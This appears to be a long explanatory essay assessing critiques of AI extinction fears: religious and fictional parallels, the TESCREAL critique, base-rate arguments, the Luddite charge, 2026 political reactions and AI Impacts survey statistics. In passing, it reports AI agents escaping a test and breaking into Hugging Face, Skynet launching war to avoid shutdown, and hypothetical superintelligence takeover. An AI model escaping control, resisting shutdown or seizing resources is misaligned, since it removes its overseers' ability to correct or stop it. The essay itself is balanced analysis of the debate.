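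## The charge that the fear repeats religious and fictional apocalypses

Critics who find the fear of AI absurd but accept that it is sincere often explain it as a much older fear applied to a new technology. People in the West grow up with stories in which the world ends or a creation turns on its maker, and on this view they now tell the same stories about computers. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) describes religious language on both sides, among people who hope AI will overcome death and people who expect it to end civilisation.

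### Paradise in a machine

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the best-known version of the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He names three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Believers feel like strangers in the world, long for a heavenly world to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They promise that machines will soon become far more intelligent than people, who will then escape death by copying their minds into computers.

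*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) relies mainly on texts. It compares books by writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with the Book of Revelation and lesser-known works such as 4 Ezra. God makes the outcome certain in the ancient texts, while evolution and ever-faster computers make it certain in the modern ones. In both, the dead will return. Moravec expects future machines to simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals. Kurzweil calls his own work a "spiritual quest". Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life for his book *Apocalyptic AI*, published the same year.

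This is good evidence about a few widely read authors, but they look forward to what the machines will do. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) explicitly extends the comparison to people who fear extinction. In Thelot's version, the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass people, is the great break in history. Superintelligence resembles a god, or the Antichrist if it only pretends to be good. Either ruin or paradise follows, and a small group of researchers sees it coming and might save everyone by solving alignment.

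Thelot lists six stages that religious and technological prophecies share: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. The stages fit the AI debate less closely than they seem to, because it is mostly optimists who predict the paradise and pessimists who predict the threat. The stages are also so broad that they can fit a true warning. Thelot's example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment, and astronomers might one day correctly warn of such an asteroid.

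Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want technology to free people from suffering and death. She also read discussions on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) reports her conclusion that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear about AI.

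One of her examples is "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment that a LessWrong member posted in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who had heard it might exist but didn't help build it. Some forum members noticed that this resembled what they had learned about hell in Sunday school. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the post, which made it more famous. In a 2016 survey of the forum, about 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without a religion. This is consistent with the idea that they inherited a religious pattern of thought, but many non-religious people who never worry about AI also grew up in religious families. Fieldwork of this kind can show how a community talks about the future, but one conference and one post are not enough to establish how most AI researchers reached their views.

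### From Frankenstein to Skynet

The fictional precedents are easier to trace. In his *Prospect* essay criticising the coverage of Coxon's resignation, Philip Ball follows the theme from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and the *Terminator* films.

Extinction was part of the theme almost from the start. Victor Frankenstein destroys the half-finished mate he had agreed to make for his creature because he fears their descendants could threaten the human species. In *Erewhon*, a writer argues that machines are evolving much faster than people and will come to rule them, and his fellow citizens destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Čapek's robots, named after *robota*, Czech for forced labour, are built on an assembly line, rebel and wipe out humanity. In the second *Terminator* film, the military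 computer Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off.

Ball argues that the AI industry has exploited this history, and that the public has been "groomed for years" to react with awe. He is surely right that the stories make the warnings easier to imagine. But the stories differ from the arguments in one important respect, the machine's motive. Čapek's robots revolt against the people who exploit them, whereas the paperclip maker has no grievance and kills people because it has another use for the materials. Skynet is closer to the arguments, since it acts to avoid being switched off. Ball also says that these stories center on whether the creation has a soul or, in modern versions, consciousness. He notes that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. But a system could seize resources without being conscious, so that disagreement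 does little to settle the risk.

### The TESCREAL family tree

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the origins of these ideas in particular movements. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, as the publisher explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism
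- extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is coming and that people should help it go well
- cosmism, which here means the hope that people or their machine descendants will spread through the universe
- rationalism, the movement for better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong
- effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good
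- longtermism

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race for human-level AI to Anglo-American eugenics in a paper presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argue that people who predict doom and people who want to speed up AI development share one vision of the future.

Their evidence is a history of the ideas, people and money behind the fear, and parts of it are striking. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts how Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence. Two years earlier he had written that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". The investor Peter Thiel helped fund the institute. At a party at Thiel's house in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced him to two founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first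 major investor, with $2.25 million. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

Some of the people who build AI and some of those who want to ban it come from the same small social world. That makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but the correlation coefficient they developed is still valid.

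In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. It does leave a lot unexplained, since it covers both people who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want governments to forbid it. Yudkowsky moved from the first group to the second, so his background alone can't account for his conclusion.

### The argument from origins

Some critics treat these parallels as a reason to set the warnings aside. Thelot concludes from them that the warnings reveal more about old, repressed fears than about what governments should do. In a September 2026 Wired interview quoted by Salon, Gebru compared true believers in the industry to a preacher who announces the end times. Geraci, who is more careful, thinks the religious promises matter because they influence public debate and funding, whether or not they come true.

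Thelot's inference is a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unsupported because what causes it has no connection with whether it is true. A stopped clock is a simple example. Someone who looks at a clock stuck at noon will think it is noon at any hour of the day. The belief may happen to be true, but the clock gives no reason to hold it. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. People fear extinction by AI because they have absorbed religious and fictional stories about the end of the world.
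2. The stories would have produced this fear whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
4. So the fact that people fear extinction by AI is no evidence that AI could cause it.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which has some support, since Butler and Čapek imagined machines replacing people before electronic computers existed. Geraci's comparison with Japan also suggests that culture influences how people react to the same technology. When Japanese factories introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers, so a machine with a spirit is less disturbing. Still, culture can make people too trusting of machines as well as too afraid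 of them.

The main evidence against the premise is timing. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but the heads of AI companies did not sign a statement about extinction until 2023, after language models had improved sharply. Amodei opposed a pause that year and called for a slower pace in 2026, citing new capabilities and the Hugging Face break-in. Their fear seems to respond to what machines can do, which a fear produced by stories alone would not. A critic can reply that technical progress merely revives an old story, and that people still get their expectation of catastrophe from the story. That is plausible for some people, and comparing equally informed researchers from different religious cultures would help test it. If their upbringing predicted their estimates of the danger better than their technical views did, the second premise would look much stronger.

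Even if all its premises are true, the charge shows only that other people's fear should carry no weight as evidence, much as a financial motive weakens a company's warning. It does not affect the arguments about how developers train AI and why different goals might lead to similar behaviour, which anyone can examine without knowing who believes them.

Stories could still mislead people about a particular step in those arguments. For example, people used to the idea of an all-powerful God may accept too easily that a very intelligent machine could do almost anything. Pinker makes a similar complaint, that people treat intelligence as a kind of unlimited power. The criticism is most useful when it is this specific, because others can then check whether anything besides familiarity supports the step.

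### Prophecies of heaven and of the bomb

A true belief can originate in fiction. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He later kept his patent on the idea secret because he knew from Wells what it could mean. A warning from Szilard about atomic weapons in 1934 would have sounded like science fiction and been inspired by it.

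Optimism about AI resembles religion at least as much as the fear does. Kurzweil promises eternal life, and Moravec promises the resurrection of the dead. Anyone who rejects the fear because it resembles Revelation must also reject these hopes, and the case against the hopes is stronger, since Geraci developed the comparison from the optimists' own books. Rejecting both would not show that AI is safe, and that question would still have to be judged on other evidence.

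Nuclear weapons are the hardest example for the critics to answer. In 1947 atomic scientists set their Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight. That warning was as apocalyptic as warnings about AI, and the weapons were real. The Salon article that quotes Gebru acknowledges that the atomic age made an apocalypse possible. An apocalyptic tone is therefore a poor guide to whether a danger exists. But many of the disasters people predicted after 1945 did not happen, and critics can cite that record without having to explain where the fear came from.

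### What to count as a failed prophecy

In 2018, scholars met to discuss AI and the apocalypse on the former lawn of the Panacea Society in Bedford, England. Geraci and Robinson tell the society's history for this reason. It began in 1919, and its members believed that Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden. The last of them was still waiting for Christ to return when she died in 2012. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which people wrongly predicted the world would end, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam.

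Critics treat such records as a base rate, the frequency with which claims of a given kind turn out to be true. Suppose someone knows only that 200 predictions of the end have all failed. A simple rule for estimating the chance that the next one succeeds, due to the mathematician Laplace, adds one to the successes and two to the total:

(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

That is much lower than Hubinger's 10%, but it is still above the 0.1% at which Jones's model recommends spending nothing.

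The list has a more basic flaw as evidence about extinction, which is that nobody would be here to compile it if a prediction of human extinction had come true. Survivors will always find that every such prediction has failed, even if they survived by luck. The list is stronger evidence against predictions of lesser disasters, such as the collapse of civilisation, because people could survive those and write about them.

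AI safety researchers can reasonably distinguish their warnings from religious prophecies, few of which offered a physical mechanism that anyone could test. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, makes a comparison that is harder for them to dismiss. It leaves out religious movements and considers only popular fears that industrial technology is about to destroy civilisation, which he dates from the end of the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. Later fears concerned worldwide radiation, mass starvation in the 1970s and the exhaustion of raw materials. Landau-Taylor thinks people usually lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it has not arrived within twenty or thirty years.

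He counts nuclear war among the failures, which is questionable because most warnings about nuclear war concern what would happen if one broke out, and no war between nuclear powers has tested them. Szilard, the physicist who was right about one terrible weapon, apparently exaggerated another. In 1950 he popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb that could make the whole Earth radioactive, which Landau-Taylor says could not work because weather spreads fallout too unevenly.

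Other predictions failed partly because people acted. Landau-Taylor himself mentions that wealthy countries made industry filter its waste and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning can also count as a failure even if it was largely right. Bombers did destroy whole cities in the Second World War, but Baldwin was wrong because civilisation survived.

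People who fear AI choose different comparisons. Price cites the engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch. Others cite encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, such as humans and the large animals they hunted to extinction. These comparisons have problems too. People remember the Challenger engineers because the shuttle exploded, but few remember engineers who objected to launches that went well. AI did not evolve by competing for food and territory, so it may not behave like a new species.

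The choice of comparison class matters because it can largely decide the answer before anyone looks at AI. The danger looks negligible if the class is religious prophecies, but close to normal if it is encounters between species. A good comparison class should share the feature that is supposed to cause the harm, and nobody has yet built a technology that can plan and act against its makers' wishes at a superhuman level, so a base rate is only a starting point.

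Geraci's use of failed prophecies shows how much other evidence can affect the argument. In *Engineering Prophecies*, written in 2018, he argues against the optimists by observing that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He grants that Moravec and Kurzweil can at least point to measurable progress, unlike prophets who rely on dreams. But he warns that exponential growth cannot last, and doubts that software suggesting replies to emails is much of a step towards godlike machines. Since then, language models have gone far beyond email replies, while copying a mind into a computer looks about as remote as it did then, so each part of the prophecy needs its own evidence.

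Landau-Taylor similarly concludes that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and he mainly objects that people jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". This is a fair test for warnings like Coxon's, which come with a date. Yudkowsky declines to give dates, which may be honest but also means that the passage of time can't prove him wrong.

### How the stories affect the debate

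The cultural criticism is more convincing when it concerns how people discuss the risk. Ball describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview on 9 September 2026 in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Her reaction was understandable, but viewers might have learned more if she had asked how the extinction would happen and what evidence supported the number. Ball gives examples of such coverage but no count, so it is unclear how typical they are.

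Familiar plots can also draw attention to the wrong machines. In October 2018 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, and Singler collected the alarmed and joking reactions on Twitter, several of which mentioned Skynet. But a robot's ability to jump has little to do with whether AI will pursue the aims its makers intend, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face eight years later had no bodies. A gradual loss of control would fit the familiar plots even less well, since it might not include any moment of revolt.

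The choice between paradise and ruin leaves out most of the futures in between. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that arguments about humanity's long-term future draw attention to imagined catastrophes with enormous hypothetical numbers and away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. The idea that a few researchers might save the world also encourages the public to leave decisions to them. Thelot asks who would be allowed into the promised paradise, given how unequally people share the benefits of technology now. Syed Mustafa Ali, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, criticises Geraci for leaving race and colonialism out of his account.

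Konstantinou thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares, although he doubts their certainty and dislikes their transhumanism. He is more afraid that alignment will succeed, and that a handful of executives, investors and military leaders will have very powerful AI that obeys them. People watching for an AI that disobeys could easily miss that danger.

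## The charge of Luddism, and what present-day Luddites say

Some critics of AI call themselves Luddites, and what they mean is close to Konstantinou's worry that a handful of people will own very powerful machines that obey them. People who want faster AI development use the word as an insult, often for those who fear extinction. Both uses go back to English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1813.

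### What the Luddites wanted

The workers named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly flattened his knitting frame with a hammer after being scolded. He probably never existed, but letters signed with his name frightened employers in several counties.

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. As Randall (2006) explains in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, most stocking knitters there rented their frames and earned a set price for each piece. When demand fell, employers cut the prices. Some also began making cheap stockings on "wide frames", which knitters had long used for other goods without dispute. Workers with little training could knit flat cloth on these frames, to be cut up and sewn into stockings. At first the knitters only pulled wires out of the offending frames, which disabled them without lasting damage. That November they raided a house in Bulwell, where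 one of them was shot dead. They smashed the wide frames and the furniture but left the ordinary frames alone.

Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces a declaration of 1 January 1812 in which the knitters threatened to destroy frames that made "spurious articles", as well as any frame whose owner paid less than the agreed price or paid in goods instead of coin. The knitters also negotiated, and some employers agreed to better prices, but others ignored the agreements. A bill to regulate the trade then failed in the House of Lords.

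In Yorkshire, the Luddites objected more directly to the machines themselves. The croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted to get rid of the shearing frames that would destroy their trade. In Stockport, a letter-writer calling himself "General Justice" promised to destroy a manufacturer's steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners". Modern admirers often say that the Luddites opposed only the misuse of machines, which is truer of Nottinghamshire than of the north. Randall considers resistance to labour-saving technology the one feature that all the protests shared, though he blames Victorian pride in industry for the idea that this resistance was blind.

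Some of the violence was against people. Two men shot and wounded a Nottingham employer who had reportedly told women complaining of a wage cut to "tell Ned Ludd". Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

### The 2015 Luddite Award

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that a thinking machine could redesign itself ever faster and "supersede" humans. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and Bill Gates said he too was concerned, as Silicon UK recounted. City AM's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award* quotes Hawking as saying that the danger was a very competent AI whose goals "aren't aligned with ours", not one that hated humans. In 2015 all three signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute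 calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Hawking and Musk also signed a second letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Washington think tank behind the Luddite Award, gave it each year to what it considered the worst obstruction of innovation. On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and invited the public to vote online:

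- "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, with Musk and Hawking named as examples
- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots"
- Vermont and other states that limited automatic licence-plate readers
- governments in Europe, China and elsewhere that favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing
- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labels
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences
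- Wyoming, for in effect outlawing citizen science
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting innovation in broadband
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food
- Ohio and other states that banned red-light cameras

The AI alarmists won in January 2016 with 27% of the vote. ITIF argued that unnecessary panic would discourage public and private investment in a technology that could raise productivity and wages. Its president, Robert Atkinson, also thought the danger was too distant to worry about. In the report on the nominees, which Gizmodo quoted, he said fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, if it ever came.

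Atkinson conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites. He called them pioneers of science and technology and acknowledged that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. He objected that their warnings had encouraged other people's hostility to technology, which could be true even if everyone who issued such warnings supported technology.

But the effect he predicted did not follow. Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark pointed out in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015) that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up. The newest example was the billion dollars promised to OpenAI, partly by Musk. A decade later, Anthropic warned investors of existential risk and still raised a record sum from them. Investment might have been higher without the warnings, but they clearly did not leave the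 field short of money.

Russell and Tegmark added that if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They compared worried AI researchers to the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and whose fields continued to flourish. They also said that they aimed to ensure that AI research continued, not to slow it down. That claim became harder to defend in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, with Tegmark as its president, asked for a six-month pause. Later critics therefore had evidence of a wish to slow AI down.

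Russell's fellow AI researchers do not seem to regard him as an enemy of their work. In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave him a $25,000 prize, partly for his leadership in creating the field of AI safety (AAAI, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner*, 2025).

### The White House and the "hoax"

By 2026 people close to the US government were making similar charges. David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, called the prediction that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea", according to NPR's *Get with the times* (2026). In July Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the end of humanity as "complete nonsense" and said it was more dangerous to scare workers and companies away from AI (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026)). Critics see a commercial motive behind the warnings, but one is at least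 as easy to see behind Huang's reassurance, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need.

David Sacks, the investor who had questioned Amodei's motives, advised Trump on AI. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and growing competition from open-source AI. Some groups that warn about AI do have wealthy donors, but that doesn't explain why Hinton left Google to speak more freely.

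President Trump went further on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. In a series of posts, he called the idea that AI will take over the world a "HOAX" and himself the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026) quotes him calling the AI hoax even wilder than "the Global Warming Scam". The comparison weakens his case, because the evidence that people are warming the planet is overwhelming.

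Trump had been less dismissive in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. He told a reporter, "We're looking at controls," but added that he did not want restrictions that would leave America second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). Vice President JD Vance also took a softer line in September, saying that Americans should not fear AI but that the administration wanted to regulate it "smartly" (Black Enterprise, 2026, *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'*). At the end of that month, Trump signed the voluntary accord on controls and audits with the leading companies.

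Trump also criticized the executives' business sense, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026)). His question is a better argument against the charge of hype, because companies promoting their products do not usually ask for regulation that would bankrupt them. The charges of hype and Luddism are hard to combine, since a person who wants to sell as much AI as possible has little reason to want it stopped.

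### The race with China

The administration's more serious argument is that restraint would let China take the lead. In June 2026 Sacks said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". He thought America could lose if it made AI companies seek approval as drug companies do, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If his estimate is right and China did not slow down, the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would use up most or all of the lead. An eleven-day stop like OpenAI's in September would use up at most about 6% of it.

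In Lindsay's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China will carry on if America slows down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. China's leaders worry about the technology. The day before Trump's posts, the minister of state security warned that AI endangered the country's security. But he also called it the main battleground of global technological competition, which could be a reason to speed up.

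The argument also assumes that winning is safe. Winning may protect America if the danger is that China will use obedient AI against its rivals. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one could kill everyone just as a Chinese one could, and the lead is useful mainly because it gives the leader some time to be careful. Sacks and Amodei could therefore agree on the size of the lead and still disagree about what to do with it.

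### What delay would cost

The best argument behind the charge of Luddism concerns the people who would die waiting. ITIF wrote mostly about productivity and wages, and Andreessen's 2023 essay likewise expects AI to improve nearly everything, but the argument is strongest when it is about medicine. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths. If a pause postponed that achievement by a year, it would cost about 6 million lives. Extinction would cost about 8 billion, so the pause saves lives overall only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

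6 million / 8 billion = 0.075%

or about 1 in 1,300.

This threshold shows why the two sides find each other reckless. For someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it removes only a hundredth of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, as in Growiec and Prettner's illustration of LeCun's view, a year's delay is never worthwhile, because even removing the whole risk would not reach the threshold. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would rise to almost 0.4%, still far below 10%.

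The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour caution, and the other benefits of AI, which would favour speed. It also assumes that people use the extra time well. If nobody did safety research during a year's delay, the delay might not reduce the risk of extinction, and patients would keep dying in the meantime.

People who want a pause can reply that they want these benefits too. Many of them build AI. Amodei and Altman run companies that would earn a great deal from curing diseases, and Yudkowsky set out to create superintelligence before he concluded it would be fatal. They mainly fear one class of system, a general AI that could outwit people and escape their control. A program that predicts how proteins fold can help find drugs without being able to plan a takeover.

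This answers the accusation of hating technology well, but it only partly answers the argument about lost benefits. The most capable general models may also be the best at medical research, and a law that stopped them would delay any cures that depended on them. A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice much less than a halt to all advanced AI, provided that lawmakers could distinguish superintelligence from other advanced AI.

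### Who owns the machines

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, accepts the label "Luddite", which Atkinson used as an insult. His book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) is a sympathetic history of the original rebellion. "The real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people," he told NPR. NPR also describes Luddite clubs on American campuses, where students give up their smartphones, and a "Summer of Ludd" in New York with events free of social media. Club members worry mostly about mental health and the power of large technology companies.

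In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant argues that the important question about automation has always been what it lets managers do, rather than how powerful the machine is. The wide frame was not a great invention, and its stockings fell apart at the seam, but it let employers sell more stockings and hire less-skilled workers.

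Merchant sees the same pattern in the accounts hundreds of workers have given him for his newsletter series "AI Killed My Job". Many illustrators used to pay the rent by making pictures for companies' internal magazines and presentations. That work was among the first to disappear, because companies will accept a worse picture if no customer sees it. Some translators now check a machine's output instead of translating, which lets employers argue that the job needs less skill and deserves less pay. Managers can also threaten to use AI when staff ask for a raise or try to organise, whether or not AI could replace them. Merchant admits that the people who write to him are a self-selected group, so their accounts show how these harms happen but not how common they are.

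He doesn't want to abolish AI. He uses Google Translate when he travels and has no objection to a tool that serves people who would never have hired an interpreter. He wants workers to have a real say in how employers introduce machines, through unions, cooperatives and law. He says cloth workers asked Parliament for similar protections two centuries ago. They wanted a minimum wage and an end to payment in goods, and some proposed a tax on machine-made cloth to support workers. Parliament refused, and in 1809 it repealed the old rules for the woollen trade.

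Bateman asks how to weigh the workers' losses against the gains to customers. Professional interpreters are expensive and hard to schedule, so a good translation device would help many people who cannot afford an interpreter. Merchant admits he has no full answer. The same question applies to the first Luddites. They were right that machines threatened their livelihoods, but later generations got cheaper clothes.

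He says little about extinction. In a *Los Angeles Times* column in March 2023, he argued that the companies selling AI want people to be afraid of it. In the Carnegie interview, he calls the China argument more than 90% specious and says he worries much more about armies using AI to choose targets faster while nobody feels responsible for the deaths.

Still, Merchant's remedy depends on how capable AI becomes. Workers can bargain because employers need them, so a strike threat has little power over a company whose machines can do all its work. Merchant loses little by ignoring superhuman AI if it is far off, but if it is as close as Coxon fears, workers would have to win their rights before it arrives or rely on votes instead of strikes.

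On 8 October 2026, the British campaign Pull the Plug published a similar attack on extinction talk, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, by the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026). Jones calls the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger criti-hype and complains that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10% without asking for evidence. He fears that people will conclude the companies are hiding everyday harms, such as copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, and will stop believing any warnings. He wants openness about how the systems work and a democratic consensus on how to regulate them. The campaign promotes citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would consider the question.

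Yet he also writes that "the existential threat is very real", and says that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack essential infrastructure. So he accepts that disaster is possible, but rejects the predictions of apocalypse and the people who make them. He goes too far when he lists loss of control among the dangers that have not happened. OpenAI's agents had already escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, which was a temporary loss of control, though nothing close to a takeover.

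### Where the two groups meet

Journalists often group people who fear extinction with people who fear for their jobs. *The Guardian Weekly* introduced Lamont's *Robot Wars* (2024) as an account of "neo-luddite experts", and counted both Yudkowsky and workers worried about their future among them. Bright's *The anti-AI uprising is here* (2026) lists extinction last among several complaints, after copyright, energy, water and jobs.

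Dee (2026), in *Fighting technology is futile*, groups them because she sees a common hatred of modern life in two attacks. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home while carrying a document about "our impending extinction". The other attack was a shooting aimed at a politician who supported a data centre. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, banned the accused man from its online forum and said he had never been a formal member. A few violent people reveal little about a movement, and Dee herself thinks that Merchant's fight with the owners is a different one. She believes that people can't stop progress and can change only "how fast it gets there", but Amodei proposes to change that speed.

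Some activists belong to both groups. Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days in September 2025 because he feared that AI systems could take control of the world. He also asked the company to repair the harm it had already done. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he had previously gone on hunger strike over climate change.

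Data centres are the most practical thing for the two groups to oppose together. People who live nearby object to the electricity they use, artists and workers object to what companies do with the computing power, and people who fear superintelligence object because laboratories need that power to train larger models. In June 2026 New York moved closer to a pause on new data centres. Sanders has proposed a national moratorium, according to Skai's *Η βίαιη αντίδραση στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη δεν είναι λουδιτισμός*. He also wants to ban superintelligence, so both groups can support him for different reasons.

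The alliance would be harder to keep together once its members had to agree on specific demands. A pause in New York could spare residents higher electricity bills, but a laboratory could train the same model in Texas. A worldwide limit on training larger models might reduce the risk of extinction while doing nothing for an illustrator whose clients already use image generators. Merchant would get much of what he wants if an AI company gave its workers half the shares and a veto over layoffs, but Yudkowsky would still expect everyone to die if that company kept racing towards superintelligence.

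## What surveys of experts show and why experts disagree

Merchant can reasonably ignore superhuman AI only if it is far off, and few people can judge that for themselves, so most rely on experts. Campaigners for a pause often cite a real figure but slightly misstate its meaning when they say that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance of extinction. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size.)

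### The AI Impacts surveys

The 10% comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its largest survey, in October 2023, used nearly the same questions as the earlier ones, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Its *FAQ* on methods puts the response rate at 15%. Grace and her colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

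About half of the researchers surveyed were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Even with the most extreme tenth excluded, the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

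AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

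So the campaigners have the right number for the latest survey, but they leave out half of the question, which covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. A researcher who expected everyone to survive but lose control of the future in 2500 could truthfully have answered 90%. AI Impacts did not ask people to split their answer between the two outcomes, so we don't know how much of the 10% is for extinction.

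The survey results are also mixed on how much priority researchers would give the risk. According to Portfolio, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

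### Medians, means and wording

The mean is much higher than the median because a few people give very high numbers. Suppose ten researchers answer as follows:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16.3%, and the two most worried researchers account for almost three-quarters of it. If the highest answer had been 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would not change. These invented answers closely match the real results from 2023. Journalists sometimes confuse the two measures. For example, IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% the mean.

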